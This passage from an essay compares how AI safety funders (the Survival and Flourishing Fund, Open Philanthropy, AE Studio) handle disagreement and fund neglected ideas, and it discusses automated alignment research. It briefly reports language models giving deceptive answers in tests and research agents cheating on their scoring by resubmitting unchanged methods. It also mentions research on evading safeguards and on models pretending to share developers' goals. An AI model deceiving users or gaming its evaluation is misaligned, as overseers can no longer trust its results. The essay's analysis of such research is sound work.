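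In O'Brien and colleagues' survey of AI safety research, raters split sharply over whether verifiable and robust architectures were tractable. A policy Delphi would be well suited to investigating why. The optimists might expect proofs about small, critical components while the pessimists imagine proofs about a whole language model, in which case they disagree mainly over the research area's definition. Or the two groups might expect different results from the same experiment, and a funder could then pay for that experiment.

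It is difficult to test whether a policy Delphi leads to better decisions, because it produces arguments rather than forecasts that can be scored. It also can't protect a view that nobody on the panel holds, and a funder can read the minority's case and still ignore it. But it costs little compared with a research programme, and it addresses a weakness in Japan's national surveys, where reporting the median left out the reasoning of the few people who expected a breakthrough.

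### How AI safety funders have handled disagreement

#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It simulates what each of its evaluators, called recommenders, would do with their own budget, rather than asking them to agree. Recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organisation. An algorithm then distributes money in turns, following each recommender's estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the funder decides how much to defer to each of them.

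The invented example below shows why this differs from averaging. Three recommenders give each of three projects a score out of ten. Each project can use $1.5 million, and there is $3 million to spend. In the last column, each recommender controls $1 million.

| Project | A | B | C | Average | Money if the average decides | Money if recommenders take turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
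| Y | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.7 | $0 | $1 million |
| Z | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |

Project Y gets $1 million even though two of the three recommenders think it is nearly worthless. Project Z, which everyone likes fairly well, loses most of its money.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 12 recommenders worked in three groups, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended funding. A simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates accounted for only $3.58 million, about a tenth. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted 89 recommended organisations, most of them working on AI.

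Some of the money went to research that a popularity ranking would probably have missed. The fund recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth's work and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which pursues the learning-theoretic agenda. It also recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track and none from the simulated average. By then, however, MIRI was working mainly on policy and communication. Recommenders can also object publicly. At least two objected to a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the recommendation still went ahead.

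The procedure protects a minority view only if a recommender holds it and the funder trusts it. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to distribute $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom Track ended up with almost $14 million and the Fairness Track with $1.8 million.

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round reports that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours, the software was unreliable, and some colleagues gave numerical estimates that did not match their views. The recommender thinks they personally read no application in full, but still guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. The fund's organiser replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that individual volunteers had approved over $8 million in faster grants that spring.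 Neither the recommender's guess nor the lists of grants measure what the research achieved, and nobody seems to have compared the fund's choices with those an ordinary panel would have made.

#### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited work in 21 areas across five categories, from ways of getting round a model's safeguards to experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on this work over five months, and it encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics before. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, so proposing an idea that was unlikely to win funding took little effort.

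The funder's staff drew up the list of 21 research areas with technical advisers, so applicants with a neglected idea still had to fit it into one of those areas or persuade the staff to look outside the list. One area explicitly invited new long-shot approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. An equal split would have given each area about $1.9 million, but being listed didn't guarantee an area a meaningful share. A count of the resulting papers wouldn't be enough to judge how well the call protected unusual work, because that depends on how the grants were distributed and which applications the staff rejected.

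#### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, the software consultancy behind Berg and colleagues' survey of alignment researchers, runs its own programme for ideas it considers overlooked. It argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches to alignment, and that the popular ones may be better than similar approaches without being the best overall. It therefore wants to try many others. Its ten initial examples included studying how the brain produces empathy, using brain signals to train AI, and designing provably safe systems.

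Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, part of Arb Research's annual survey, estimates that 15 people work on the programme and lists three papers. One paper develops self-other overlap, an idea from the original ten. The researchers trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, hoping this would make the models less deceptive. One small model's rate of deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in a simple test scenario. This is a real result for an idea few others were pursuing, although a model that stops deceiving in one scenario may still deceive in others.

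The programme looks especially for methods that make models both safer and more capable, which companies are more likely to adopt. This preference excludes neglected ideas that would make a model safer but less useful. Three papers are also too few to estimate how often neglected ideas succeed, particularly without a record of the ideas the company tried and abandoned.

### Whether cheap trials can replace judgement

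If testing an idea cost almost nothing, a funder could test every plausible one and would hardly need to predict which would work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came close to this for ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce each problem in small, openly available models.

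Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to improve scores on several tests at once, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also checked the results on a test the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

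Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full two-day run of five agents cost under $1,000, not counting the computing for the experiments. A researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200.

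The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it included some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. Funders may be more interested that, with such fast feedback, starting 30 further runs from the researchers' ideas made no clear difference.

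Even though trials were cheap, the agents tended to follow the dominant literature. One basic technique accounted for 98% of their methods on flattery and 95% on power-seeking. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the scores were as good or better. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. A rule that protects unusual ideas can therefore be useful even when trials are cheap, but two problems are too few to show how often.

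All this depends on a reliable score. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky result. Monitors could catch this because the rules and tests were clear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that much alignment research has no such checks. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

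Many neglected ideas can't be tested quickly. Self-other overlap can be tested by training a small model for half an hour, but no such test can show whether a mathematical theory of agents will hold for systems far more capable than today's. Making trials easier to run will probably help the neglected ideas that are easy to score and leave the others further behind. This is close to Wentworth's worry that researchers choose problems because they are easy to work on.

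### Favouritism, accountability and wasted money

A person who can fund a project alone can also favour friends or a pet theory. Conflict-of-interest rules help with the clearest cases. For example, ARPA-E passes a proposal to another director if the usual one has a conflict. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI, the third-largest recipient. Neither took part in the Freedom Track, which accounted for about 97% of the money recommended for MIRI. In earlier rounds, the fund barred recommenders from funding organisations with which they had a conflict. Intellectual sympathy is harder to regulate, because in a small field the people best able to judge an obscure theory have often worked with its supporters.

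These methods can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. ARPA-E's directors usually leave before the results are clear. Recommenders change from year to year, and three of the 12 in 2025 chose to stay anonymous, though anonymity may make people more willing to back a strange idea if they fear embarrassment. A lottery avoids favouritism in the draw itself, but rejected applicants learn nothing from losing.

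Most unusual projects will probably fail, so a funder has to decide how many failures to accept. If it sets aside 10% of its budget for projects half as likely to succeed as its usual ones, it should expect about 5% fewer successes. That is a small loss if some of the unusual successes are much more valuable. The loss would be far larger if the funder chose all its projects this way, or if organisations learned to win over one enthusiastic supporter and stopped trying to answer everyone else's objections.
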